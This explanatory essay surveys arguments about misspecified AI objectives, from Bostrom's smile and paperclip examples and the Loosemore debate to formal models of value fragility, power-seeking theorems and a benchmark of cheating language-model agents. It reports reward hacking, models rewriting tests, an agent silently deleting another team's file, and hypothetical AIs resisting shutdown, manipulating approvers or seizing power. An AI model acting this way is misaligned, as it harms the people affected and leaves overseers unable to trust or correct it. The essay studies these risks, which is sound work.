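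The first repair rules out one method but still counts smiles as success, so the AI acts one step earlier in the nerve pathway and gets the same result. The next repair changes the goal from smiling to happiness. This is an improvement, but the programmers now have to define happiness in terms the AI can compute, and a definition based on pleasure permits the electrodes. According to Bostrom, programmers would have similar trouble defining justice, freedom or human rights.

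A commentary published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, suggests that when people hear the goal "make us smile", they imagine an AI telling jokes. Their natural biases tend to keep them from seriously considering destructive solutions, such as paralysing people's faces into smiles, but an AI might lack those biases.

The three examples suggest a weakness in repairing a goal by adding clauses, since each new clause excludes only a solution that somebody has already thought of. Bostrom concludes that people should worry about a goal even when it looks good to them. The examples cannot prove that every possible wording would fail, and no sensible programmer would give a powerful AI a three-word goal.

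### Hibbard and Yudkowsky on smiling faces

The AI researcher Bill Hibbard proposed in 2001 that a superintelligence should be hard-wired to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, with that happiness as its reward. Yudkowsky asked whether such an AI, once powerful enough, would fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Turchin and Denkenberger later included this smile maximiser in their grid.

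In *Re: Two draft papers*, a message to several mailing lists, Hibbard (2006) replied that the scenario is inconsistent because it assumes an AI intelligent enough to rule the world yet unable to tell a smiley face from a human being.

Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could easily tell human smiles from smiley faces, as could an ordinary neural network, because the images differ. He worried about how the AI would classify them. Suppose its training data contains three human smiles marked "plus", and some dogs, cats, boats and a car marked "minus". Later it encounters smiley faces for the first time. A rule that accepts only human smiles fits the training data perfectly, but so does one that also accepts smiley faces. Nothing in the new images shows which rule the trainers had in mind. Yudkowsky compared this to a story about an army project in which a network meant to detect camouflaged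 tanks learned to detect cloudy days. He argued that a network the size of a planet would have made the same mistake if given the same examples.

Hibbard answered that learning would correct the error. People constantly rely on a shared understanding of how to classify things, and almost everyone agrees that a microscopic smiley face is not a human. A sufficiently intelligent mind would learn to classify as people do, "if its reinforcement value for learning classifications is to agree with humans". Hibbard had already given up hard-wired recognition. In a 2004 paper, he proposed that the AI keep learning what people count as happiness, with their agreement as the reward.

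Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem to recognizing agreement. An AI designed to seek signs of agreement might build microscopic loudspeakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" The AI could rule out the loudspeakers only if it already classified agreement as people do. He added in 2011 that even with a perfect definition of a smiling human face, the AI would make as many such faces as the available matter allowed.

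Hibbard seems right that a superintelligence could learn the human classification, and that continued learning is safer than a fixed detector because people can correct mistakes as new cases arise. But his reply depends on the reward tracking real agreement rather than some sign of it, which was a large part of what was in dispute. Continued correction also depends on the AI not interfering with the people who correct it.

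Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), aimed at Yudkowsky's institute, predicted that corporations would have their AIs value profit and governments would have theirs value political and military power, unless a strong public movement forced them to do otherwise.

### Why a limited goal may not help

Part of the trouble with the smile and paperclip goals is that they have no upper limit. A fixed target sets one, but the AI could never be completely certain of its count. Bostrom illustrates this first with an agent whose goal is exactly 32 paperclips and then, in his 2014 book, with an AI whose final goal is to make exactly one million.

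Suppose the AI assigns a value of 1 to a world with exactly a million paperclips and 0 to any other. The expected value is then the probability that there are exactly a million. Suppose it starts with a 1% chance of having miscounted, and that each independent recount would miss an error one time in ten. After one clean recount, the chance of an error is about 0.1%. After two it is about 0.01%, and after ten it is about one in a trillion. An eleventh recount would still raise the expected value very slightly, whereas switching itself off would not.

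In practice, repeated counts of the paperclips are not independent, because one faulty camera could spoil all of them. The AI therefore has a reason to build different instruments, and then more computers to consider whether it has misunderstood what a paperclip is. Its infrastructure can keep growing even though the number of paperclips is limited.

Another remedy, known as satisficing, is to have the AI accept a result that is good enough. For example, it could stop looking once it had a plan with a 95% chance of success. Members of the reading group pointed out that people usually behave this way, as the economist Herbert Simon observed. Bostrom replies that the threshold determines which plans are acceptable, but not which of them the AI will choose. A plan to cover the planet in inspection equipment would also meet the threshold, and an AI might come up with it first if "maximise the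 probability of success" were the simplest plan to find.

This reply shows that satisficing does not guarantee a modest plan, but not that a satisficing AI would usually choose an enormous one. If the AI considered small, ordinary plans first, it would build a factory, make the paperclips and stop, so the outcome depends heavily on how it searches.

Penalizing further effort would help more directly. In the example above, suppose each recount carries a penalty of one millionth of the value of success, and the AI can correct any error it finds. It would stop after four clean recounts, because the expected benefit of a fifth would be slightly less than the penalty. Grace mentions short time horizons, aversion to risk and goals that take few resources to fulfil as other ways to make vast investments unattractive. Her readers suggested caps on energy, computing time and the area in which the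 AI may act.

All of these limits depend on measuring the right thing. An AI that pays for the electricity it uses may be able to set up a second machine whose electricity is not counted. The limit is then another proxy, though perhaps an easier one to get right than human happiness.

One reader thought the difficulty was exaggerated and proposed asking for ten paperclips "without killing people or otherwise disturbing or destroying the world". The reader argued that anyone who can specify ten paperclips should be able to specify the rest. This seems too optimistic for an AI with hand-written goals, because every action disturbs something, and deciding which disturbances matter takes far more knowledge of human concerns than recognising a paperclip does. The argument is stronger for an AI that already understands ordinary language.

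### The Riemann hypothesis

Some goals have a natural end point but might require any amount of work to reach. The standard example is proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. In LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an AI asked to prove it turns all the matter in the solar system into computers, exterminating humanity in the process. The idea may have come from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Bostrom uses it as an example of infrastructure profusion, and it is a particularly clear one because the proof itself would be harmless and welcome.

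On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked on with Claude, the company's AI model. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes the hypothesis as one of the biggest open problems in mathematics until AI solved it. In the announcement, reproduced at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says that he guided the work towards a promising setting and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

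The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis did not take the resources of a solar system. It is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which computers can check mathematical arguments. That is enormous by human standards, but Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that one independent program checked the full proof in less than 28 minutes.

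The episode is weak evidence about an unbounded maximiser, because Claude was not acting as one. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) attributes the result to "judicious and patient prompting" of an unreleased model. Claude was helping a person who wanted a proof, and people controlled its computing resources. An earlier attempt is in one respect more informative, because it failed. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a member of staff asked Claude that summer to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis, and that Claude only improved a known result on a related problem. An AI that would sacrifice anything for a proof would then have had a reason to seek more computing power, and Anthropic does not report that Claude did so. This fits the view that asking an AI to solve a problem need not give it a final goal of solving it at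 all costs, but it tells us little about an AI that did have such a goal and the means to pursue it.

The checking of the proof also illustrates the problem of the million paperclips. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, and several independently written programs checked it. Two of those programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory. After about a day, the communities declared "full confidence" and congratulated Alpöge. Nobody thought it worth building new computers in case all the existing ones shared a fault, but an AI that valued only the probability of being right might have done so.

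Mathematicians also had to guard against a proof that satisfied the request only to the letter. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, pointed out on the day of the announcement that experts must still check what the theorem in the Lean code really states. The communities therefore wrote out the hypothesis in a separate file and used two tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. They ran the checks on an inert copy of the proof so that malicious code in the original could not interfere. These precautions worked because mathematicians already had a precise, agreed statement of what they wanted, which nobody has for a goal such as happiness.

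Yudkowsky saw the proof mainly as a warning about capability. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he argued that the methods should generalise to anything that can be definitively tested, including making AI better at making AI. If he is right, Bostrom's assumption of a very capable system looks more realistic than before, though this doesn't settle whether such a system would value only one thing.

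### Loosemore's objection

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that scenarios of this kind are incoherent. The title refers to a suggestion by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Loosemore's argument has roughly five premises:

1. An AI that could do this against everyone's will would have to be intelligent enough to be unstoppable.
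2. An AI that intelligent would know that its own reasoning is fallible. Many of its abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut some searches short.
3. The programmers would tell it that the drip is not what they meant, which is strong evidence that something in its design or reasoning has gone wrong.
4. To go ahead regardless, the AI would have to treat its own conclusions as beyond question. Loosemore calls this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility".
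5. No coherent system could know that it is fallible and also act as if it were infallible.

In a longer version of the essay, Loosemore adds that an AI that ignored such evidence about the drip would probably have ignored inconvenient evidence throughout its development, so it could never have become superintelligent. He expects a system with this flaw to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to take more context into account.

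Bostrom answers that the AI might understand what the programmers meant, but its final goal is to make people happy in the sense written into its code, and the programmers' intentions matter to it only if they help with that. This reply challenges the third premise, which conflates two kinds of error. False beliefs are errors by the AI's own standards because they make its plans fail, whereas a badly written goal is an error by the programmers' standards. The AI can believe, correctly, that the drip would maximise what its code calls happiness and that its programmers regret writing the code. These beliefs are consistent, and neither requires the AI to think itself infallible.

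People are in a similar position with respect to evolution. Humans evolved sexual desire because it led to offspring, yet people who know this still use contraception without feeling they have made a logical mistake.

The orthogonality thesis supports the reply, but only by claiming that an AI could understand its makers and still be indifferent to their wishes. Loosemore has a stronger case on whether people would build such an AI.

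Loosemore points out that programmers could include checking code that compares the AI's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea, but warned that an AI told to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains so that they approved of everything. Loosemore asks why the AI would do this before checking whether they approved of the rewiring. He argues that Yudkowsky has given efficiency priority over everything else without saying so, and that programmers could rank it lower.

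Loosemore is right that a rule requiring approval before every action would, as written, forbid the rewiring. But the rule fails if the AI treats approval only as something to maximise, because rewired programmers would give plenty of it. Even a strict rule leaves difficult cases, because an AI has to describe a plan to ask about it, and a persuasive description can win approval that a fuller one would not. Changing the order of priorities is therefore a sensible repair, but not as trivial as Loosemore suggests.

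The debate began with AIs that have explicit, hand-written goals. Loosemore thought a different design was more promising, one with many small interacting parts, no single goal statement and high sensitivity to context. Today's language models are much closer to that design than to the logical machines he criticised. They learn what words mean from vast amounts of human writing and use that same general understanding to interpret instructions. A model asked to make people happy can explain why a dopamine drip would be a terrible answer. For such systems, a catastrophe caused by misunderstanding a short request is much less plausible than it seemed in 2006 or 2014.

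But the reply to Loosemore never assumed that the AI would misunderstand people. Developers also train language models with rewards, and those rewards can favour answers that win approval over answers that deserve it, much as Yudkowsky's chirping loudspeakers would. A model might learn to do what people mean, or it might know what they mean but learn to do whatever scores well. Its behaviour could be identical in either case whenever doing what people mean also scores well. Its ability to explain its makers' intentions doesn't show which it has learned. Better evidence comes from tasks where following the intention lowers the score, such as a coding task that a model can pass by rewriting the tests, as some models have done.

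## The argument that an incomplete objective leads to catastrophe

The smile and paperclip examples each concern one badly chosen goal. A more general argument holds that almost any incomplete goal would end badly if a sufficiently capable AI pursued it. It has five premises:

1. People care about many things, and designers can put only some of them into an AI's objective.
2. A capable AI finds the plans that score highest on that objective, including plans nobody else has thought of.
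3. The goods that the objective counts compete for resources with the goods it leaves out, so beyond some point the AI can raise its score only by sacrificing the omitted ones.
4. Some omitted goods are so important that a world without them has little value, however much it has of everything else.
5. Nobody stops the AI or corrects its objective in time.

If all five are true, the result is a catastrophe that nobody intended. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes an example from computer scientist Stuart Russell. People ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given every living person several tumours, because trials on everybody are the fastest way to find a cure. The objective includes speed but not the test subjects' health, and the example assumes that nobody can stop the trials.

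Few people dispute the first premise, but the conclusion doesn't follow without the other four. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that not every proxy becomes harmful when maximised, and that stronger optimisation does not always make things worse.

### Fragile value

Yudkowsky defended the fourth premise in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, the wish not to repeat the same thing over and over. It finds the best single experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feelings that people enjoy but not the things those feelings are about, so it feels that it has made discoveries and helped friends without doing either. A third has every human value except valuing conscious experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he is unsure whether this third mind is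 possible.

Yudkowsky concludes that a future whose goals do not derive in detail from human morals would contain "almost nothing of worth". He says that any one of several omissions would destroy nearly all value, but that others would not.

Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence need not share people's sense that endless repetition is pointless, because the human kind of boredom is a quirk of evolution. In his view, most maximisers would explore their options for as long as exploring was worthwhile, and then repeat the best one they had found.

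A commenter on *On the fragility of values* objected that a thing can be plentiful without anyone maximising it. Nobody aims to produce carbon dioxide, for example, but the modern world produces a great deal of it. The commenter also thought that people value autonomy mainly for what it brings, in which case an objective could leave it out and lose nothing of final value. By-products are poor protection against an AI that looks for the most efficient plan, because it would drop any that made the plan less efficient. Still, the objection shows that omitting a good from the objective does harm only when the good uses resources that the AI could put towards its score.

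### Twelve units and three goods

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of this competition. In the model, people want more of each of the world's attributes, but physical limits prevent them from having as much as they like of everything. A designer gives a robot an objective that includes only some of these attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world in ways that raise its score.

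Suppose people have 12 units of some resource, with 2 units in good *a*, 2 in good *b* and 8 in good *c*. A robot whose objective is √a + √b gives no weight to *c*, so it moves all 8 units from *c* to the other two goods, leaving 6 in *a*, 6 in *b* and none in *c*. How bad this is depends on how people value the three goods together.

| Value to people | Start (2, 2, 8) | On the way (4, 4, 4) | End (6, 6, 0) |
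|---|---|---|---|
| a + b + c | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| √a + √b + √c | 5.66 | 6.00 | 4.90 |
| ln a + ln b + ln c | 3.47 | 4.16 | Minus infinity |

If the goods are perfect substitutes, people lose nothing from the omission. With square roots, they end up about 13% worse off than they started. With logarithms, the loss is infinite, and this is the only row in which value is fragile in Yudkowsky's sense. The robot does the same thing in all three rows, so the fourth premise is a claim about what people value, and no fact about the AI can settle it.

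The infinity comes from the logarithm. The product *abc* ranks worlds in the same order but goes from 32 to 64 to 0, which sounds less dramatic. The difference matters for decisions under risk, because someone with logarithmic values would refuse any gamble with even a tiny chance of losing all of the third good, whereas someone who valued the product might accept it.

In the lower two rows, the world improves before it gets worse. With square roots, people are better off than at the start until *c* falls below about 0.9 units. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found a similar pattern in their example, a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Optimising an objective that included any two of these eventually left the designers worse off than before.

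Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Diminishing returns are one way to meet the first condition. If both hold, pursuing a fixed, incomplete objective eventually pushes utility below any given level, whatever route the robot takes.

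The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose at least one unit of *c* is guaranteed to survive, so the final state is (5.5, 5.5, 1). With square roots, the final value is 5.69, slightly better than at the start. With logarithms, it is 3.41, which is slightly worse than at the start, but without the guarantee the loss would be infinite.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to forbid the robot from changing anything its objective leaves out. In the example, this would hold *c* at 8, which is safe but useless, because the robot cannot improve on an even split of the remaining 4 units.

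The other remedy is to keep updating the objective. At (2, 2, 8), people value an extra unit of *a* or *b* more than an extra unit of *c*, so the incomplete objective is the right one for now. At (4, 4, 4), the best possible allocation of the 12 units, they value an extra unit of each equally and should switch the robot off.

This second remedy is guaranteed to improve outcomes only if the robot wastes no resources, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and does not interfere with their ability to give it a new objective. If it might waste resources, the only way to rule out a loss is to switch it off immediately. The model therefore supports the argument when the objective is fixed, but it also shows how much the argument depends on the premise that nobody intervenes.

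### Errors in a nearly complete objective

The objectives in this model ignore some goods altogether. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report Neth's objection that an objective could instead take account of every good in a simplified way. They then study objectives that agree with human values almost everywhere.

In one example, an agent controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. People give a value of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight on, 0.7 and 0.4 to the two ways of turning only one train, and 0 to turning both, which causes a crash. The agent's objective gives the same values to the first three states but a value of 1 to the crash, so the agent will choose the crash even though its objective is wrong about only one of the four states.

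Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no state perfect, a guarantee that allows an error in even a single state cannot exclude every catastrophic objective. The guarantee can safely allow more error when people consider more states perfect. When states vary continuously, some catastrophic objectives satisfy the guarantee however strict it is.

These theorems show that catastrophic objectives can pass the test, but not how often they would. Suppose training gives the agent a random value between 0 and 1 for one of the four railway states, and each state is equally likely to be affected. The agent prefers the crash only if the crash is the affected state and its value exceeds 0.9, which has a 2.5% chance of happening. Now suppose there are 50 terrible states and the agent has an independent random value for each. The chance that at least one exceeds 0.9 is more than 99%. Real errors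 are unlikely to be independent, but the calculation shows why strong optimisation matters. An agent that searches many states for the highest value will tend to find the ones it has overrated.

For this reason, Cross and colleagues favour designs that limit optimisation. One is the quantilizer, which picks from, say, the top 5% of actions instead of always taking the one with the highest score.

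### Outcomes as the measure of success

Yudkowsky argues in *Complexity of value* that an AI would need a large amount of data in its preferences to act well without consulting people further. In the paper that describes the grid agent, Marklund and colleagues try to calculate how much.

The argument concerns consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. A deontological objective scores the actions themselves, as when developers train a system to imitate people. Consequentialist objectives are attractive because a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to do it. But the agent is then free to use methods the designer would never have considered, such as inducing tumours in people to test treatments, as in Russell's example.

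To say what counts as a catastrophe, the authors compare an agent's performance with two baselines:

- Contemporary value is the best expected result from a policy that contains no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. An untrained humanoid robot, for example, would probably fall over and lie there, which achieves nothing but leaves the world much as it was.
- Primordial value is the best expected result when an agent that understands the environment maximises an objective unrelated to the designer's preferences. The authors expect this to be far lower, because the agent would competently rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal.

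Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, which lies somewhere between the two.

In their November paper, Marklund and colleagues call primordial value problematic because it relies on assumptions about what an agent with an unrelated goal would achieve. They replace the pair with the baseline value and orthogonal value described earlier. If these are V₀ and V⊥, then performance V is catastrophic to degree η when

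V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V₀.

In a toy grid world, V₀ is about 7.8 and V⊥ is 0, so a performance of 3.9 is catastrophic to degree 0.5.

The paper illustrates the new definition with a player of the building game Minecraft who has spent years building a city. Orthogonal value is roughly the value of a world in which every cell holds a random block. Such a world would almost certainly contain no city, which would be a catastrophe for the player but not the worst possible outcome. If the player is terrified of spiders, a city of giant spider-shaped buildings would be worse, and a random world would almost certainly not contain that either.

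### How much a safe objective has to specify

The March theorems use the older pair of baselines. Theorem 1 gives a lower bound on I, the number of bits of information about the designer's true preferences that a safe objective must contain:

I ≥ D / p, where D = T log₂(T/B) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − B)).

Here T is the safety threshold, and B is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. The attainability of an outcome is the probability that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The attainability of the most attainable outcome is p.

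Suppose T is 0.5, B is 0.01 and p is one in a million. Then D is about 2.33, and the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes, roughly the size of a short novel in plain text.

The paper's simplest case shows where the two factors come from. Every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and the outcomes fall into a million groups. Only one group will be attainable, and the designer does not know which. The agent will choose the outcome in that group that ranks highest on its objective. If the objective contains no information about the designer's preferences, this outcome has a 1% chance of being safe. Raising the chance to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits of information, and the designer has to supply them for each of the million groups because any of them could be the attainable one.

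The bound is much more sensitive to attainability than to the baseline term.

| Attainability (p) | Baseline term (B) | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.01 | 23 bits |
| 1 in a million | 0.01 | 0.3 megabytes |
| 1 in a million | 0.000001 | 1.1 megabytes |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.01 | 290 gigabytes |

A designer could plausibly supply the amounts in the first three rows. The bound becomes prohibitive only if outcomes are far less attainable than one in a million, or if safe outcomes are far rarer than one in a million.

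For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues treat an outcome as a complete record of future prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But describing an outcome completely usually takes far more information than picking out a safe one. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, picking out a safe one takes about seven bits, however long its full description is. It would take a terabyte only if the odds against finding a safe outcome at random were a number with trillions of digits.

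Safe outcomes could nevertheless be very rare. Suppose a Minecraft world counts as safe only if it contains a particular million-block building in a particular place. There are 440 kinds of block, so the chance that a random world contains the building is about one in 2^8,800,000, which corresponds to 8.8 million bits. With an attainability of one in a million, the bound would be about half a terabyte. In practice, the player would probably accept a vast number of slightly different buildings, which would lower the bound.

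### Learning from similar outcomes

Theorem 1 also assumes that the designer's rewards for different outcomes are independent. Under this assumption, an agent that learns that a blackout on Monday is bad learns nothing about a blackout on Tuesday. Real systems don't have to learn preferences this way, and the authors acknowledge this limitation.

Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption by dividing outcomes into cells. All the outcomes in a cell have the same reward, but the rewards of different cells are still independent. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the attainability of the most attainable cell.

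Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps. They consider an environment without chance events, in which the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable. A cell is then no easier to reach than any single outcome inside it, so the bound doesn't change.

The result depends mostly on that condition, which seems unrealistic for broad cells. One such cell might contain all the futures in which the electricity grid runs about as well as it does today. Each exact future is extremely unlikely, but a capable agent could almost always reach one of them, if necessary by doing nothing. If this cell has an attainability of 0.9 and the other numbers are unchanged, the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to fewer than three. A single cell like this is enough to lower the minimum that far, because the formula uses only the most attainable cell.

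When the bound is low, the theorem no longer rules the objective out, but the objective is not necessarily safe, because the agent might still choose a strange future that the objective overrates. The difficult question is how much an AI can infer about strange futures from ordinary ones, and the paper leaves other forms of generalisation to future work.

Theorem 1 also assumes that knowing which outcomes are attainable gives no information about the designer's preferences. But the authors' November paper stresses that people have already shaped the world to suit themselves, so an agent could learn something about what they want from the world's present state. The March paper mentions learning from the environment as a possible remedy, along with feedback from the designer while the agent works.

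The paper says its results apply to "any objective produced by modern industrial AI development pipelines". It also concedes that developers often stop training early and deploy a system with fixed parameters, and that such a system does not explicitly optimise an objective in use. The system might still behave as if it did, but the theorems do not show that it would.

### Limited optimisation

Theorem 3, called Goldilocks' Law, gives a more hopeful result. However little information the designer can supply, there is an objective of that size and a level of optimisation at which the agent does better than contemporary value. The agent starts from a mixture of policies that are harmless on average. It may move away from them to get a higher score, but the penalty for doing so grows with the distance. The theorem requires only that some of these starting policies sometimes turn out better than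 others.

In the example of the 12 units, the ideal level of optimisation would take the world from (2, 2, 8) to (4, 4, 4) and no further. That level is hard to find, and the theorem provides no method for finding it. The robot's own score does not show when to stop, because it keeps rising, from 2.83 at the start to 4.00 at the best point and 4.90 at the end.

Developers already use rough versions of this idea. They penalise a language model for drifting too far from the model they started with, or they stop its training early. Both methods also limit how useful the model can become, so a developer who believes a competitor will push further has a reason to push further too.

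### Whether such an AI would seek power

The premise that nobody stops the AI often rests on instrumental convergence, which would give a capable AI a reason to seek power and resist interference. Thorstad argues that this reasoning is incomplete. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but that doesn't mean Thorstad would rob a bank, since other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. To predict a catastrophe, one has to show that AI systems would probably want power enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it.

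Imperfect alignment is not enough to show that an AI would cause a catastrophe. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to worry about it. Thorstad thinks some misalignment this mild is quite likely, and identifies two much stronger kinds that could support the argument. An AI might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people ("catastrophic underweighting"), or it might value some other goal so highly that a feasible amount of it would outweigh that harm ("rapid swamping").

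Thorstad doubts that training would produce either. When asked about Russell's scenario, the OpenAI language model GPT-4o refused to give people tumours and said it would aim to reduce suffering. But as with the dopamine drip, a model that can explain what is wrong with a plan might still follow it if doing so raised its reward.

Some researchers have tried to prove that power-seeking is likely. The best-known theorem, published by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, concerns an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each. They proved that, across all the ways of reassigning the same rewards to different states, at least as many favour the agent keeping its future options open as favour closing them off. As a simplified example, suppose an agent can settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is shutdown. If each state is equally likely to have the highest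 reward, the agent avoids shutdown three times out of four.

Thorstad makes three objections:

- The theorem is about avoiding shutdown. This matters most if an AI already wants to disempower people, because it explains why they could not just switch it off. It does not show that the AI would want to disempower them in the first place.
- Engineers could exploit the same counting argument. They could replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. With 100 such states and three others, the agent would choose Dreamland about 97% of the time. If a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting is really one option, then counting states was never a good guide to its behaviour.
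- The number of possible reward assignments says little about the one an agent has. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, but this does not make a decent person likely to harm her. Training, like upbringing, makes some values much more likely than others.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) offers the best reply to this criticism, though it responds to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. Tarsney defines power by the range of results, including gambles between results, that an agent could bring about. If one position offers everything that another does and something more, no agent that maximises expected utility can do worse by choosing it, and some agents do better. An agent that stays switched on can usually still choose to do nothing, so survival gives it at least the options that shutdown does. This argument compares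 real options instead of counting relabelled ones, so Dreamland does not undermine it. An awake agent that can enter Dreamland later has all of Dreamland's options as well as its own.

But real choices seldom have this form, because gaining one option usually means losing another. Tarsney proves that without more information about an agent's goals, no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what it will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent eliminate any one of them, leaving an equal chance of each of the other nine. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first position, because it can be sure of avoiding that outcome. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 25% chance of success instead of 11%.

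The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Every expected-utility maximiser ranks this at least as high as any other position, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Instrumental convergence therefore predicts much more about an AI with a good chance of controlling everything than about one among many rivals of similar strength. Even then, the AI might not seize power if it expected to do well without it or if the drawbacks were too great. One agent's power also doesn't always reduce another's. In Tarsney's example, each member of a very deferential group ordering pizza could get any topping by suggesting it.

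Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, and allows that training might reliably make them averse to seeking power. The reply therefore does not refute Thorstad's point about training. But it clarifies that human disempowerment must count as bad in the AI's own goals if it is to outweigh the attraction of near-absolute power.

An objective can leave out the cost of human disempowerment and still look mostly right. In the model with three goods, the robot gives the omitted good a weight of zero. If that good is people's control over their own future, the objective catastrophically underweights it, even though it is right about everything else. The green tea example can also go wrong if the value of tea never levels off. Suppose an AI values each extra cup at 1 and human disempowerment at minus a trillion. It would not take over the world for ten cups,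 but it would if controlling the world's farmland for centuries promised more than a trillion cups. If each further cup were worth less, so that the total value could never reach a trillion, the same AI would leave people in charge.

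## What present AI systems do with narrow objectives

The best-known example of a real system with a narrow objective is an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described in 2016. Players usually try to finish the course ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored about 20% more on average than human players.

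The agent learned by reinforcement, trying many actions and becoming more likely to repeat those that led to high scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lap takes 100 seconds and passes 40 targets worth one point each, while a circle in the lagoon takes six seconds and hits three targets. In 100 seconds, a racing boat earns 40 points and a circling boat earns about 50. Once the agent finds the circle, training will keep it there, and collisions matter only if they lower the score. The designers could fix this particular fault by rewarding progress around the course.

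Specification gaming, or reward hacking, is scoring well on a stated objective without doing the intended task. In an early case from 2017, researchers at DeepMind wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one. They rewarded the agent based on the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block upside down, which raised that face without any stacking.

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, started a public list of AI systems gaming their objectives in 2018, and it had about 60 entries two years later. In one, a program playing Tetris paused the game forever just before it would have lost. In another, people judged a simulated robot hand from video, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it seemed to be holding the ball. The list shows that many kinds of system game their objectives, but not how often, because people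 contribute surprising cases and leave out training runs that went as planned.

These cases have the same form as Bostrom's perverse instantiations. But the boat agent had no concept of a race, so its behavior is weak evidence in the dispute between Bostrom and Loosemore over whether an AI that understood its makers' intentions would still act against them. Agents built on language models are better evidence, since they can usually explain what a task is for.

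### Cheating by language-model agents

The security company Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 such agents in December 2026. An agent's score in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is the share of runs in which it cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios use 11 environments, and the company runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a forbidden boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it.

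| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent was asked to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It did so by deleting a large file that another team was still using, and it didn't report the deletion. The request hadn't mentioned the other team's work, so the case resembles, on a small scale, the catalogue entries in which people are in the way of a goal that doesn't mention them.

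These scores are imprecise. Faisal gives an error range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so the order of the best few models is uncertain, though the gap between them and the worst is clear. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. It pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

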